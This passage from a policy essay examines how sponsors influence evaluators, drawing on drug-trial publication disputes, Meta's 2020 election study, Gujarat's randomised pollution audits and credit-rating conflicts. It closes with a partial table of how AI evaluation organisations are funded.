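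Meta may not have meant to punish anyone. Platformer's sources cite shifting priorities and budget pressure, and Meta was cutting costs elsewhere to pay for AI infrastructure. But a company that wanted to retaliate could give the same reasons, and staff who fear for their jobs can become more cautious without being threatened. There is no direct evidence that the Board has softened a decision to protect its funding, but the shorter funding periods and Meta's greater power over the trustees make that more likely than it was in 2019.

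The Scott Trust avoids this problem because it owns a newspaper group that earns income, whereas the Oversight Board's trust owns only a company that spends money. To spend $30 million a year indefinitely at a 4% withdrawal rate, the Board would need an endowment of $750 million. That is more than two and a half times what Meta had announced by 2022. A long notice period would be cheaper. If Meta had to keep five years of costs in the trust at all times, about $150 million, it could still stop funding the Board, but the members could keep publishing for years afterward.

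## Control of data and publication in drug trials and platform research

Meta's Oversight Board could publish whatever it liked but had to rely on Meta for its facts. Scientists who work with a company's money or data have the same problem, and many also face limits on what they may publish. Three clauses in the research contract determine what outsiders learn. The first covers who holds the data and who may analyse them, the second gives the sponsor a right to review drafts before submission to a journal, and the third covers whether the sponsor can stop publication.

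Some of these powers have ordinary uses. A company may need time to apply for a patent before a paper reveals its invention. The University of California allowed sponsors 30 days to comment on a draft and another 60 if they were filing a patent, according to Rennie's *Thyroid Storm* (1997), an editorial in the medical journal JAMA. But a contract can also give the sponsor an unstated veto over publication. If it makes all the study's data confidential and requires the sponsor's consent to release confidential material, researchers can't publish their results without that consent.

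### Betty Dong and Synthroid

In 1987 Flint Laboratories wanted proof that its thyroid hormone pill, Synthroid, worked better than other versions of the same drug. Synthroid dominated a market worth $600 million a year, helped by the company's claims that competing pills were not equivalent. Flint approached Betty Dong, a pharmacist at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), about a study to compare them. The year before, she had published a letter recommending Synthroid and one other brand over the generics, and both she and Flint expected the study to favour Synthroid.

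The contract Dong signed in 1988 made her data confidential, "not to be published or otherwise released without written consent" from Flint. The university forbade such clauses, but it did not generally require a central review of contracts until 1993, and Dong assumed the wording was routine.

Dong's team gave patients with underactive thyroids Synthroid, another brand and two generics in random order, each for at least six weeks. The researchers did not know which product a patient was taking. They had their results by the end of 1990, and eventually reported that all four products met the FDA's test of equivalence and that most patients could switch between them. They estimated that switching could save $356 million a year.

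Boots Pharmaceuticals, which had taken over Flint, spent the next four years attacking the study. It complained to the university's chancellor, all the vice chancellors and several department heads. Two university investigations found only minor, easily corrected problems. JAMA accepted the paper in November 1994 and scheduled it for 25 January 1995. Dong withdrew it twelve days before that date. University lawyers had once reassured her that such clauses had never prevented publication, but a new lawyer thought this one would. The university would not defend the researchers if Boots sued.

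Boots was up for sale at the time, and in March 1995 the chemical company BASF bought it for $1.4 billion and made it part of its subsidiary Knoll. That summer, while Dong could not publish her data, company employees published their own reanalysis of it. The reanalysis reached the opposite conclusion and did not credit her team. Its lead author was an associate editor of the journal that printed it.

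No court overturned the clause. The Wall Street Journal reported the story in April 1996. In November the FDA told Knoll that it had broken the law by misbranding Synthroid, and noted that the company had not disclosed Dong's results. Knoll agreed later that month to stop blocking the paper, and JAMA published it in April 1997, more than six years after the study ended. The company apologised for suppressing the study but still called it badly designed, the Los Angeles Times (1997) reported.

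Rennie was JAMA's deputy editor and had an affiliation with UCSF, so he was hardly neutral, but his account draws on letters from the company, the university and the FDA. He argues that the university should have told Dong to publish and promised to defend her, and he doubts that the company would have sued. The university could also have asked a judge to rule on the clause before publication, but the plan was dropped because the researchers feared a long court fight and thought they might have to face a later lawsuit alone.

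### Nancy Olivieri and Apotex

Nancy Olivieri, a blood specialist at Toronto's Hospital for Sick Children, faced threats from a sponsor over a safety finding. She was testing deferiprone, a drug that removes excess iron from patients who need regular blood transfusions. The Canadian drug company Apotex sponsored two of her trials. *The Olivieri Report* (2001), from an inquiry set up by the Canadian Association of University Teachers (CAUT), shows that the 1993 contract for a randomised trial kept all information secret during the trial and for a year afterwards unless Apotex agreed to release it. The 1995 contract for a long-term trial had no confidentiality clause.

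By August 1995 the drug seemed to be losing its effect in 10 of 21 patients in the long-term trial, which would expose them to dangerous levels of iron. Apotex disputed this. In 1996 the chair of the hospital's ethics board told Olivieri to revise the consent forms to tell patients about the risk. She submitted the new forms on 20 May. Four days later Apotex ended both trials and warned her of legal action if she told patients or anyone else about the risk.

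Apotex therefore had no contractual basis for its threats about the long-term trial's data, but nobody seems to have noticed at the time. A confidentiality clause can deter a researcher from publishing results it does not cover, because the researcher would have to risk a lawsuit to find out whether it applies.

Olivieri told her patients anyway. In February 1997 she found that the drug might also worsen liver scarring, and she reported this to patients and regulators despite further warnings. On her lawyers' advice she withdrew a summary of her findings from a conference that April. She resubmitted it after learning that Gideon Koren, her former collaborator, was presenting there with an Apotex employee. Koren used data from the same two trials and described the drug as effective and safe. He did not disclose in his presentations that Apotex was funding his research.

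Apotex never gave its consent and had not withdrawn its warnings when the inquiry reported in 2001. Olivieri's findings came out because she defied the company, supported by an ethics board's instruction and by lawyers from the Canadian Medical Protective Association, a doctors' mutual defence organisation. She also had a duty to warn patients, which outweighed any promise of secrecy. Dong had a weaker argument for breaking her contract, because her finding would have saved patients money but none of them was in danger.

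Olivieri's employers gave her no effective support for more than two years. The University of Toronto's policy allowed sponsors to ban publication for 12 months after a project ended, so officials would probably have approved the 1993 contract if they had seen it. The university was also negotiating with Apotex over what would have been the largest donation in the university's history. In 1999 the university's president wrote to Canada's prime minister, at Apotex's request, to oppose changes to drug patent rules, and later apologised. A sponsor can have influence over a researcher's employer even when it has none over the researcher, although these events do not prove that the university neglected Olivieri to protect the donation.

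CAUT had taken Olivieri's side before the inquiry finished. The hospital had earlier commissioned a review from Arnold Naimark, a former medical dean, who faulted her for not reporting the second risk to the ethics board. The CAUT inquiry, which had access to more documents, found that she had no such duty because the trials had already ended, and that Koren had given Naimark false testimony. CAUT's *Supplement to the Report of the Committee of Inquiry* covers later decisions by independent bodies and her exoneration. European regulators gave deferiprone a restricted licence in 1999, but patients had a right to hear about a suspected risk whether or not Olivieri was right.

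### How common the restrictions are

In 1994, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University reported that 35% of agreements at joint university-industry research centres let the sponsor delete information from a publication, and just over half let the sponsor delay publication. The power to delete information is similar to the redaction rights that some AI companies hold over outside evaluations.

Michelle Mello, Brian Clarridge and David Studdert surveyed research administrators at 122 American medical schools and received 107 responses, according to the blog post *A Troubling Study of the Contracts* (2005). More than 85% of the administrators said they would not let a sponsor decide whether results were published. But *Drug trial agreements called into question* (Croasdale, 2005) reported that half would let the company draft the article, 24% would let it insert its own statistical analyses,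 and 41% would let it stop researchers from sharing data with third parties after the trial.

These figures describe what administrators said they would accept. California Healthline's *Many Medical Schools Allow Broad Pharmaceutical Industry Involvement in Clinical Research* points out that Mello and her co-authors could not examine the contracts themselves. Toronto also had a publication policy, but Olivieri still signed a consulting contract with Apotex in 1995 that violated it.

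*Agreements between Industry and Academia on Publication Rights* (Kasenda, von Elm and colleagues, 2016) examined 647 protocols for trials with industry involvement that six ethics committees in Switzerland, Germany and Canada had approved between 2000 and 2003. Of the 456 that mentioned a publication agreement, 393 (86%) gave the company the right to disapprove a manuscript or at least to review it. Only 39 put no constraints on the researchers, and most of those were for trials the researchers had sponsored themselves.

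The 86% includes rights to review as well as rights to disapprove, because the wording was often too ambiguous for Kasenda and colleagues to separate the two. They cite a smaller study of 88 Danish protocols, which found that companies could have prevented publication in half of the trials. All these protocols date from before Mello's survey or from about the same time, so they can't show how many vetoes remain today.

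Readers could rarely have learned about publication restrictions from the published articles, so authors' disclosures are a poor substitute for reading the contract. Among 268 published trials whose agreements the researchers could read, 197 articles did not mention the agreement. Another 25 articles suggested that the authors had been free to publish as they wished, but the protocols for 18 of those trials contained restrictions.

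Many agreements also left the data with the sponsor. A Duke University team found that, at the median medical school, only 1% of agreements guaranteed authors of multicentre trials independent access to all the data, as Duke Health reported. Researchers usually had the data from their own hospital, which isn't enough to check a result based on data from dozens of hospitals. Even authors who are completely free to publish can therefore depend on the company's analysis.

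### Why rigorous trials can favour the sponsor

The largest body of evidence on sponsorship comes from a 2017 review by Andreas Lundh and colleagues for Cochrane, a network that reviews medical research. The review combined 75 studies comparing more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*. Industry-sponsored studies reached favourable conclusions about 34% more often than others. Yet they did no worse on standard quality checks, such as whether researchers had properly randomised patients, and did better at keeping patients and doctors unaware of who was getting which treatment.

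Part of the gap may not be due to bias. A company that pays for a large trial has usually seen promising results already, so its trials should succeed more often than trials of less promising treatments. But a sponsor can also bias a trial before it begins, through choices that the standard checks don't cover. *Negative pressure wound therapy*, a study of missing trial data for a wound treatment, lists choosing an inappropriate comparator among the practices that researchers associate with industry sponsorship.

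Suppose a company compares its new painkiller with half the usual dose of an old one. Even if it assigns patients at random, hides the treatments perfectly and reports every result honestly, the new drug will probably look better than it would against a full dose. In *Why Olanzapine Beats Risperidone, Risperidone Beats Quetiapine, and Quetiapine Beats Olanzapine* (2006), Stephan Heres and colleagues reviewed trials that compared newer antipsychotics with each other. The sponsor's drug came out ahead in 90% of the company-sponsored trials, even though the drugs can't all be better than one another.

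The makers of Synthroid and deferiprone made design choices with similar effects. Before the dispute with Dong became public, Boots researchers had published a study suggesting that Synthroid and a competing brand differed in how well the body absorbed them. The study followed healthy volunteers for 48 hours, although the hormone's half-life is more than seven days. The FDA called the article misleading. Apotex applied for licences using a short-term safety trial that did not measure every patient's liver iron and liver tissue at the start, so it was unlikely to detect either risk Olivieri had found.

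Sponsorship predicts outcomes more strongly in some areas of research than in others. *Association between funding source, methodological quality and research outcomes*, a review of 67 trials of infant formula with added probiotics or similar ingredients, found no significant link between funding and conclusions. But 32 of 40 industry-funded trials were positive (80%), compared with 7 of 11 trials with other declared funding (64%). With so few independent trials, the review could easily have missed a real difference.

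### Trial registration

Trial registration is meant to stop sponsors from hiding trials or changing their aims afterwards. Researchers enter a trial in a public database before it starts and state which outcomes they will measure. In 2005 leading medical journals began refusing to publish unregistered trials. A supporter quoted in Psychiatric News (2005) said this would prevent companies from altering their analysis plans once the trial was over.

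In practice, registration only makes such changes visible to people who look. The COMPare project, led by the doctor Ben Goldacre, checked 67 trials in five leading medical journals against their registered or published plans. It found that 58 had discrepancies serious enough for the team to write to the journal. Editors published fewer than half of the letters.

Registration also can't correct a biased design, because a company can register an unfair comparator as easily as a fair one. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* examined 409 influential trials with industry funding. The results favoured the sponsor in 90% of the trials with a publicly available protocol and in 84% of those without one, a difference that could be due to chance. Highly cited trials are not typical, since successful drugs attract attention, but publishing the protocol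 did not appear to make results less favourable in this sample. The study recorded data as available to others for only five of the trials.

### The 2020 election study on Facebook and Instagram

In 2020 Meta, then called Facebook, agreed to an unusually open study of how its platforms affected that year's US presidential election. Seventeen outside academics worked with Meta's researchers. Some consenting users stopped using Facebook or Instagram for a time. Others saw posts in reverse chronological order, or without reshared content.

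The academics had the final say on the design, the interpretation and the text of the papers. Meta paid for the study but not for the academics' work, and they hired their own publicity team. Meta's *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023) described the academics as fully independent. Some had other ties to the company. The two academic leaders, Talia Stroud and Joshua Tucker, disclosed research funding from Meta, and Stroud also disclosed paid consulting.

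Meta kept control of the data. The academics could check code and watch on a shared screen as Meta's researchers ran analyses, but they could not work with individual users' raw data on their own computers. Academics who want that access often become temporary employees of the platform, which this group had decided against. Meta could also block an analysis on privacy or legal grounds, and it did not let the academics invent new features to test.

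Michael Wagner, a communications professor at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, was the official observer of the Facebook election project. He spent more than 500 hours in its meetings and conducted 41 interviews. In an assessment published in the journal Science with the first papers in July 2023, he judged the studies rigorous and trustworthy but said the project was not a model for future collaborations. He called the arrangement "independence by permission" and concluded that it "is not independent at all", according to Times Higher Education's *Is Facebook election project a model for research on big tech?* (2023).

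Wagner explained his reasons in *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*, an interview with Hendrix (2023). One team had asked for data on which users were connected to each other, and Meta had refused. After *Science* accepted the team's paper, a Meta researcher remarked that the team could have used network data, because another team was working with a different kind of it. Wagner could not tell whether this was concealment or a misunderstanding. Former Meta employees told him that the company's researchers would answer a precise question truthfully but were unlikely to volunteer anything.

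Meta's researchers also recommended finishing the experiments first. They had told Wagner that these papers were the least likely to find large effects. The advice was reasonable because experiments are quicker to analyse and easier to place in leading journals, and the academics agreed to it. The first headlines therefore mostly suited Meta, because the experiments found that changing the feed or removing reshared posts had not reduced polarisation.

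According to the Columbia Journalism Review, Wagner and several of the academics said Meta had supplied virtually all the data they requested and had not tried to influence the research. Their account is strong evidence against open pressure, but weaker evidence that they had all the relevant data, since they could not have requested data they did not know existed.

Meta could also interpret the findings in public. Nick Clegg, its head of global affairs, wrote that the findings added to evidence that key features of Meta's platforms do not cause harmful polarisation on their own. Science objected to his interpretation, and Wagner thought it went beyond what the papers had found. Meta had wanted to publish Clegg's statement before the papers came out, but waited after Stroud and Tucker protested.

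### The changes to the news feed

In one of the Science papers, Andrew Guess and colleagues compared Facebook's usual algorithmic feed with a reverse chronological one. The share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in the usual feed. A reader might conclude that Facebook's algorithm normally protects people from misinformation.

But Meta changed the usual feed during the experiment, which ran from 24 September to 23 December 2020. Around the election, it made 63 emergency changes to limit false claims of voter fraud. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) pointed out that Guess's team had not reported these changes. Using a separate dataset from Meta, they found that untrustworthy sources' share of news views fell by about 24% after the election.

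By a rough calculation, if the emergency changes caused the whole 24% fall and had applied throughout the experiment, the usual feed without them would have shown about 22% less untrustworthy content than the chronological one, instead of 41% less. The true correction is probably smaller, because the experiment began almost six weeks before the election. Bagchi and colleagues also measured untrustworthy content differently from Guess's team, and their dates do not match the experiment's exactly. But if false claims surged after the election, the effect of the changes may have been larger than 24%.

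Guess and colleagues had already acknowledged in their paper that a different ranking system might have produced different results. In reply to the criticism, Meta and its research partners said the company had no control over the paper's conclusions, and Meta said it had been open with the researchers about its actions at the time. Science's editor decided no correction was necessary, according to a Wall Street Journal report reposted on Slashdot as *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*. But the journal published an editorial, Thorp and Vinson's *Context matters in social media* (2024), out of concern for how people would cite the paper before the next election.

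Meta could affect the result without influencing the paper's text, because it ran the feed that served as the comparison. Changing that feed during the study was like a drug company changing the control group's pills halfway through a trial. Nobody has shown that Meta made the changes to improve its results, and it had an obvious reason to limit false claims about an election. The academics had registered their plans in advance, but this did not prevent Meta from changing its algorithm.

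Meta could have fixed this problem without releasing raw data by giving the academics a dated log of major changes to the feed to publish with their results. Bagchi and colleagues want platforms to disclose such changes routinely. They could detect the fall only because Meta had previously released the other dataset. As of September 2024, Meta had not updated that dataset since 2022. Munger argues in *What did we learn about political communication from the Meta2020 partnership?* that academic studies are too slow for platforms that change constantly, and that regulators should compel companies to measure and disclose their own effects. Outsiders would still need access to the underlying data to check what the companies reported.

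## Taking the choice of evaluator away from the company evaluated

The best evidence on what happens when companies can no longer choose their evaluators comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues report a two-year experiment they ran with the state's regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. Some plants kept hiring their own auditors, while others had to accept a randomly assigned auditor paid from a central pool.

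### How plants bought their audits

In 1995 farmers sued the state of Gujarat for letting factories dump waste into an irrigation canal, and the High Court ordered outside audits of highly polluting plants, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019). 3ie, which funds evaluations of development programmes, helped pay for the experiment. Each plant hired and paid a certified audit firm. The firm visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in the plant's air emissions and waste water, and sent a report to the plant and the Board.

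The court had added safeguards requiring audit teams to get a new certificate every two years and barring firms from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row. A firm that filed inaccurate reports could also lose its certificate. The three-year limit resembles the rotation that Moore and colleagues wanted for accountants, but without their ban on dismissal. Firms also still had a reason to be lenient, because a reputation for lenient reports could bring them work from other plants.

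Prices suggest that many auditors did little of the required work. Plants and auditors told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees ($200 to $300 at the time). Plants that chose their own auditor paid about 24,000 rupees on average, while taking and analysing all the samples at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. Some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements they reported. The Board distrusted the reports and barely read them, and industry had sued to have the audit requirement scrapped because the Board ignored the results.

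### The experiment

The sample was all 473 eligible plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat, Gujarat's two largest cities. Most made textiles. The researchers randomly assigned 233 of them to new rules for 2009 and 2010 and left the other 240 under the old ones.

| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | The plant chose | The researchers drew lots |
| Fee | Negotiated, about 24,000 rupees on average | A flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool |
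| Re-checks | None that auditors knew of | Surprise visits to re-measure 20% of readings |
| Pay for accuracy | None | From the second year, 35,000 to 52,500 rupees depending on how closely the auditor's readings matched the re-checks |

Staff from engineering colleges did the re-checks, typically ten days after the auditor's visit, measuring the same pollutants at the same points in the plant. Near the end of the second year, they also re-checked a sample of the plants that were under the old rules, without warning the auditors, so the researchers could compare reported and actual pollution in both groups.

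Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in the air, compared with 59% in the re-checks. Auditors reported that 73% of plants were just under the limit, at 75% to 100% of it, compared with only 19% in the re-checks. Across all pollutants, auditors' readings were within the limit 29 percentage points more often than readings from the re-checks.

The new rules cut that gap by about 80%, to roughly five points, but did not end false reporting. Auditors still reported 39% of plants as just under the particle limit, compared with 14% in the re-checks.

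Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time, including 15 of the 34 firms in the second year. These firms reported compliance 18 percentage points less often at plants assigned to them by lot than at plants that had hired them. The improvement therefore did not come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones. The gap also suggests that much of the old misreporting was deliberate. Moral seduction can slant a judgment about ambiguous accounts without the auditor noticing, but an auditor who writes down a reading without taking a sample knows the reading is made up.

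When the researchers measured pollution again about six months after the last audits, it was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants under the new rules. Nearly all of the improvement was in water pollution, and the small change in air pollution could be due to chance. A few very dirty plants under the old rules increase the estimated effect. Capping the most extreme readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

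Accurate audits reduced pollution mostly at the dirtiest plants, so the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. These were also the plants the Board was most likely to punish. When its own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off the plant's utilities over 70% of the time, compared with less than 10% for readings less than one and a half times the limit.

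Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and produced a benefit of $7,300. They warn that the effect might fade after two years, for example if the people doing the re-checks began to collude with the auditors.

### Which part of the package worked

The experiment can't show how much each part contributed, because every plant under the new rules got all of them. The sample was too small to test them one by one, and Duflo and colleagues expected some to be of little use alone. A plant could bribe an auditor chosen by lot if nobody re-checked the readings. Re-checks would do little to deter auditors if a reputation for leniency still brought in customers, and auditors whose fee doesn't cover the laboratory bill have a reason to invent numbers no matter who appointed them. In the earlier arithmetic, the lottery lowered p, the re-checks raised q, and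 the better fee gave auditors more to lose if they were struck off.

Some evidence helps separate the effects of the individual changes. From the first season, before any bonus for accuracy, auditors under the new rules reported more pollution, so the bonus can't explain the whole effect. When the bonus began in the second year, reported pollution at those plants jumped by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the trend. Nothing similar happened at the other plants, so the bonus is a likely cause, although it was not randomised. There were also tentative signs that auditors who had recently been re-checked at a plant under the old rules became more accurate at other such plants, where they had not previously expected re-checks.

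The effect of the central pool is the hardest to judge. The researchers raised the money for the study themselves, so the experiment did not test a levy on the plants. The experiment also compared a generous fixed fee with an inadequate negotiated one. The results might have been much the same if plants had paid 45,000 rupees directly to a randomly assigned auditor, with no power to withhold the money.

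### Gujarat after 2015

The Board's leaders approved the reform in 2012, but a court had ordered the audits, so it had to agree to any change. Random assignment and set fees, which the plants pay, began across the state in 2015. Software now matches auditors to plants, so neither the auditors nor the Board can influence who audits whom, according to *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study by J-PAL, the research network that ran the experiment.

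The Board adopted the parts of the reform that took away the plants' choice of auditor, but not the on-site re-checks, the part that could catch an auditor lying. 3ie found that as of 2019 the Board's officials were still reviewing the reports at their desks. A former official said that the Board had taken up only the "practicable" suggestions and left the rest for later. Nobody explained why, but 3ie suggests a shortage of staff or money, or the influence of existing auditors.

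In 2022, India's national auditor, the Comptroller and Auditor General (CAG), published a critical review of air pollution control in Gujarat. One chapter, *Other important issues*, examines audit reports on 26 industrial units for 2017–18 and 2018–19. Some pollution figures in them did not match the Board's inspections or the plants' continuous monitors. Only six reports gave the total quantity of pollutants emitted, and five of those miscalculated it. The state replied that its limits apply to concentrations, not total quantities. The reports were not public.

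These findings do not show that auditors had gone back to falsifying readings, because pollution varies from day to day and honest measurements can differ. The CAG also had no comparison with reports from before the reform, and its sample included power stations, refineries and cement works, whereas the experiment mostly covered textile plants. Surprise re-checks within a few days would have helped to settle whether the mismatches were innocent, but the Board was short of people to do them. The state had abolished 223 of the Board's 728 posts in February 2018, while the number of industries the Board supervised had more than tripled since 2008.

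Two other states, Odisha and Andhra Pradesh, considered Gujarat's system and did not adopt it. In August 2025 the national government issued rules for environmental auditors across India. Rule 13 of the notification by the Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) requires random assignment, but rule 3 also lets auditors take on audits "upon assignment by the project proponent", the company behind the project. The two rules are hard to reconcile unless random assignment applies only to official audits, which the text does not specify. Rule 14 leaves fees to later guidelines. An agency must monitor auditors' performance, but the rule requiring this sets no minimum number of re-checks.

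Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) points out that the rules do not address conflicts of interest over how auditors are paid. It quotes Debadityo Sinha, an environmental policy specialist, warning that the agency could become "pliant to industry or government pressures" unless it stayed independent. In March 2026 the government gave the agency's role to the National Productivity Council, which is under its commerce and industry ministry. In mid-2026, the council's *About Environment Audit Designated Agency* still listed the auditors' application forms as available "soon".

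### When Standard & Poor's started charging issuers

Credit rating agencies assess how likely a borrower is to repay its bonds. They once sold their ratings to investors, but in the 1970s they began to charge the companies that issued the bonds. Moody's switched in 1970 and Standard & Poor's (S&P) in 1974. In the four years between, issuers paid Moody's but not S&P, although both agencies rated many of the same bonds.

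*Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compared S&P's ratings with Moody's ratings of the same bonds. When only Moody's charged issuers, S&P's ratings were lower. After S&P also began to charge issuers, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared.

The increase in S&P's ratings in 1974 was limited to bonds for which S&P had more to gain from pleasing the issuer, namely those likely to bring higher fees and those of lower credit quality. A recession or a change in S&P's methods could also have moved its ratings that year, but a general change in method would probably have affected other bonds too. Another study, which Duflo and colleagues cite, similarly found that the ratings of an agency paid by issuers and one paid by investors differed more when the issuer-paid agency had more business at stake.

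Jiang and colleagues show that who pays can affect a rating, but they don't show which rating was right. S&P may have been too harsh while investors were paying. Investors have interests too, since a fund that already owns a bond loses money if the rating falls. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) describes preliminary evidence that raters paid by investors lean towards their clients' positions, though less so when the rated company's own investors are sophisticated. Changing who pays may therefore replace one bias with another unless the payer also loses the power to choose the rater.

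### Ratings shopping and the proposal to stop it

By the 2000s banks were packaging thousands of mortgages into securities and paying agencies to rate them. Kalkar and colleagues describe how a bank could go to another agency if the first would not give a security the top rating, AAA. Investors relied on the ratings, and when the American housing market collapsed, many top-rated securities lost much of their value.

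This "ratings shopping" can inflate published ratings even if every agency is honest. Agencies sometimes disagree about a complicated security, and a bank that publishes only the best rating it receives will mislead investors on average. Shopping also gives each agency a reason to relax its standards. Duflo and colleagues cite research on one agency in which the team that monitored existing securities judged complex debt products more accurately than the team that rated new business.

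In 2008 New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, reached an agreement under which banks paid credit rating agencies up front. An agency would then lose less by giving an unwelcome opinion, but the bank could still choose a different agency next time.

In May 2010 the Senate went further, voting 64 to 35 for an amendment by Senator Al Franken under which a board overseen by the SEC would have assigned an agency to rate each new security of this kind. The issuer would still have paid the agency but no longer chosen it. In the final law, the Dodd-Frank Act, Congress instead told the SEC to study the idea and set up an assignment system if it judged one necessary. In its December 2012 report, the SEC recommended only a public discussion, which took place the following May. It then took no further action on the proposal.

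Opponents had argued that agencies would compete less on quality if they were assigned work, and that investors might mistake an assigned rating for a government endorsement. A board assigning the work would also have struggled to tell which agencies deserved more of it. Re-checks in Gujarat could expose a false pollution reading within days, but it can take years to discover that a bond rating was too high.

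That difficulty gives some support to *Getting Rid of Issuer Pay Will Not Improve Credit Ratings* (Lucas, 2023), which argues that removing the incentive to inflate ratings would not be enough to make them accurate. An agency with guaranteed work may do it carelessly. But this is a stronger argument for adding checks to assignment, as the Gujarat experiment did, than for letting issuers shop for ratings. Assigning ratings would also have left the agencies' other income untouched. Moody's earned $2.3 billion from ratings in 2015 and $1.2 billion from other services, according to Money and Banking's *Credit ratings and conflicts of interest*.

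### The Health Effects Institute

In every market Duflo and colleagues knew of in 2013, the audited party hired its own auditor. A few institutions have taken away part of that choice.

The Health Effects Institute, founded in 1980, funds research on the health effects of air pollution. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the world's motor vehicle makers jointly fund the institute. One committee of scientists oversees the research and another reviews the results, both independently of the funders. Car makers therefore can't choose the researchers or block a paper. They can stop contributing, but the institute would then be funded only by the EPA, which regulates them.

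The institute's best-known test concerned the Six Cities study. Harvard researchers had followed about 8,000 adults in six American cities and reported in 1993 that the death rate was 26% higher in the most polluted city than in the least polluted, after adjusting for smoking and other risks. The EPA relied on this work when it set new limits on fine particles in 1997. Industry groups and members of Congress demanded the raw data. Harvard had promised the participants confidentiality, so it asked the institute to arrange an independent reanalysis instead.

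The institute picked a team led by Daniel Krewski of the University of Ottawa and gave it access to the data. In 2000 the team reported a difference of 28%, almost the same as the original, and added that the risk seemed greater for people with less education.

The car makers had helped to pay for a result that supported tighter limits on pollution, but the result suited the institute's other main funder, the EPA, whose limits depended on the study. Joint funding like this works because the funders want opposite things, so neither can easily buy the answer it prefers. A fund supported only by companies in the same industry lacks that protection, because all of them may prefer lenient evaluations.

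### The fees behind the US audit regulator

After the Enron scandal, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002 to inspect the firms that audit listed companies. Listed companies and securities brokers must pay the board an "accounting support fee" or face legal action, so no company can punish it for a harsh inspection by withholding money. The SEC approves the board's budget.

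But the fee pays only for inspecting the auditors. Each company still chooses and pays the firm that audits its books, and can replace it. The American system is thus similar to Gujarat's re-checks without the random assignment of auditors, a combination that Duflo and colleagues expected to provide only weak incentives. Three former SEC chairmen had supported requiring companies to rotate auditors, but Congress left this out of the law.

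The PCAOB's secure funding also did not stop a firm it inspected from using the prospect of jobs to gain influence over individual inspectors. Between 2015 and 2017 the accounting firm KPMG recruited PCAOB staff and, with help from an employee still at the regulator, obtained confidential lists of the KPMG audits due for inspection. In 2019 KPMG paid $50 million to settle SEC charges over this and over cheating in its internal training exams.

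### Reviews by a "skilled person"

Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) can order a bank or other financial firm to undergo a review by an outside expert, known as a skilled person. The FCA either appoints the reviewer itself or lets the firm appoint one, subject to the FCA's approval. The firm pays in both cases. The FCA decides what the review must cover and receives the report.

When the FCA appoints the reviewer, the firm loses nearly all its influence over who does the work. A consultancy appointed by the firm needs both the firm's nomination and the FCA's consent, so it has a reason to be known as acceptable to both. Many of these consultancies also sell other services to banks, so their future income may depend on the industry even if the FCA chose them for a particular review.

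The FCA commissioned one such review of how the Royal Bank of Scotland had treated struggling small businesses. The consultancy Promontory found that inappropriate treatment was widespread, even though the bank paid for its work. The FCA at first published only a summary, and a parliamentary committee released the full report in February 2018. Having the regulator appoint the reviewer instead of the bank had not given the public a right to read the report.

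### Costs of assignment and pooled funding

A lottery may pick someone who does not know the subject. This mattered little in Gujarat, where any certified team could take the standard samples. A large bank's accounts take much longer to learn, so Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning financial auditors for more than a year at a time. Kalkar and colleagues propose a pooled fund for AI evaluators. They would select only from those with the right expertise and let a company object to an evaluator over a documented conflict or gap in qualifications. If only two or three evaluators qualify, though, the company can guess who will get the work and offer all of them other contracts.

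Assigning evaluators also removes a customer's power to reward good work. Even under Gujarat's old rules, there was some evidence that auditors with a reputation for accuracy could charge more, presumably because some plants valued a credible report. An administrator can replace that reward by paying for accuracy, but only if it can measure accuracy reliably.

Someone must also run the lottery, set the fee and organise the checks, and a company that can't influence its evaluator may try to influence that administrator instead. In the Gujarat experiment, the researchers ran the lottery and set the fee themselves, and had a strong interest in doing so honestly. Under India's new rules, the government can give the administering agency binding directions and end its appointment early over its performance. The government also controls some large polluters, including the power company NTPC, so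 the state may sometimes be both the funder and the subject of an evaluation.

An administrator can weaken evaluation without interfering in any individual case. If the fee is too low, auditors will invent measurements, as those paid by the plants did under Gujarat's old rules, and if the budget for re-checks is small, they can take more risks. Politicians can also attack the body that holds the money. In 2025 the House of Representatives voted to abolish the PCAOB and transfer its work to the SEC, and the plan failed only because it broke the Senate's rules for budget bills.

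A regulator funded by compulsory fees can still have to negotiate repeatedly with the companies it evaluates. Since 1992 American drug companies have paid fees towards the FDA's review of their products. No company can choose its reviewer or withhold the fee after a rejection. But Congress has to renew the programme every five years, and before each renewal the FDA negotiates with the industry over the fees and over targets such as review times. These negotiations give the companies some influence over the terms of all reviews, even though they have lost their influence over individual ones.

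## How AI evaluation organisations are paid and staffed

AI companies still choose their own outside evaluators, and no common fund pays for the work. Kalkar and colleagues point out that an evaluation usually happens because a company has agreed to it or commissioned it. Evaluators get their money from donations, governments, fees from the companies they test, product sales, or a mix of these. Some also use the companies' models for free.

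| Evaluator | What it examines | Main money or support |
|---|---|---|
| METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit | Whether developers could lose control of their AI agents | Donations, some government money, free use of companies' models |
| Transluce, a nonprofit | Model behaviour such as deception and manipulation | No fee for its current work at OpenAI, which covers computing costs |
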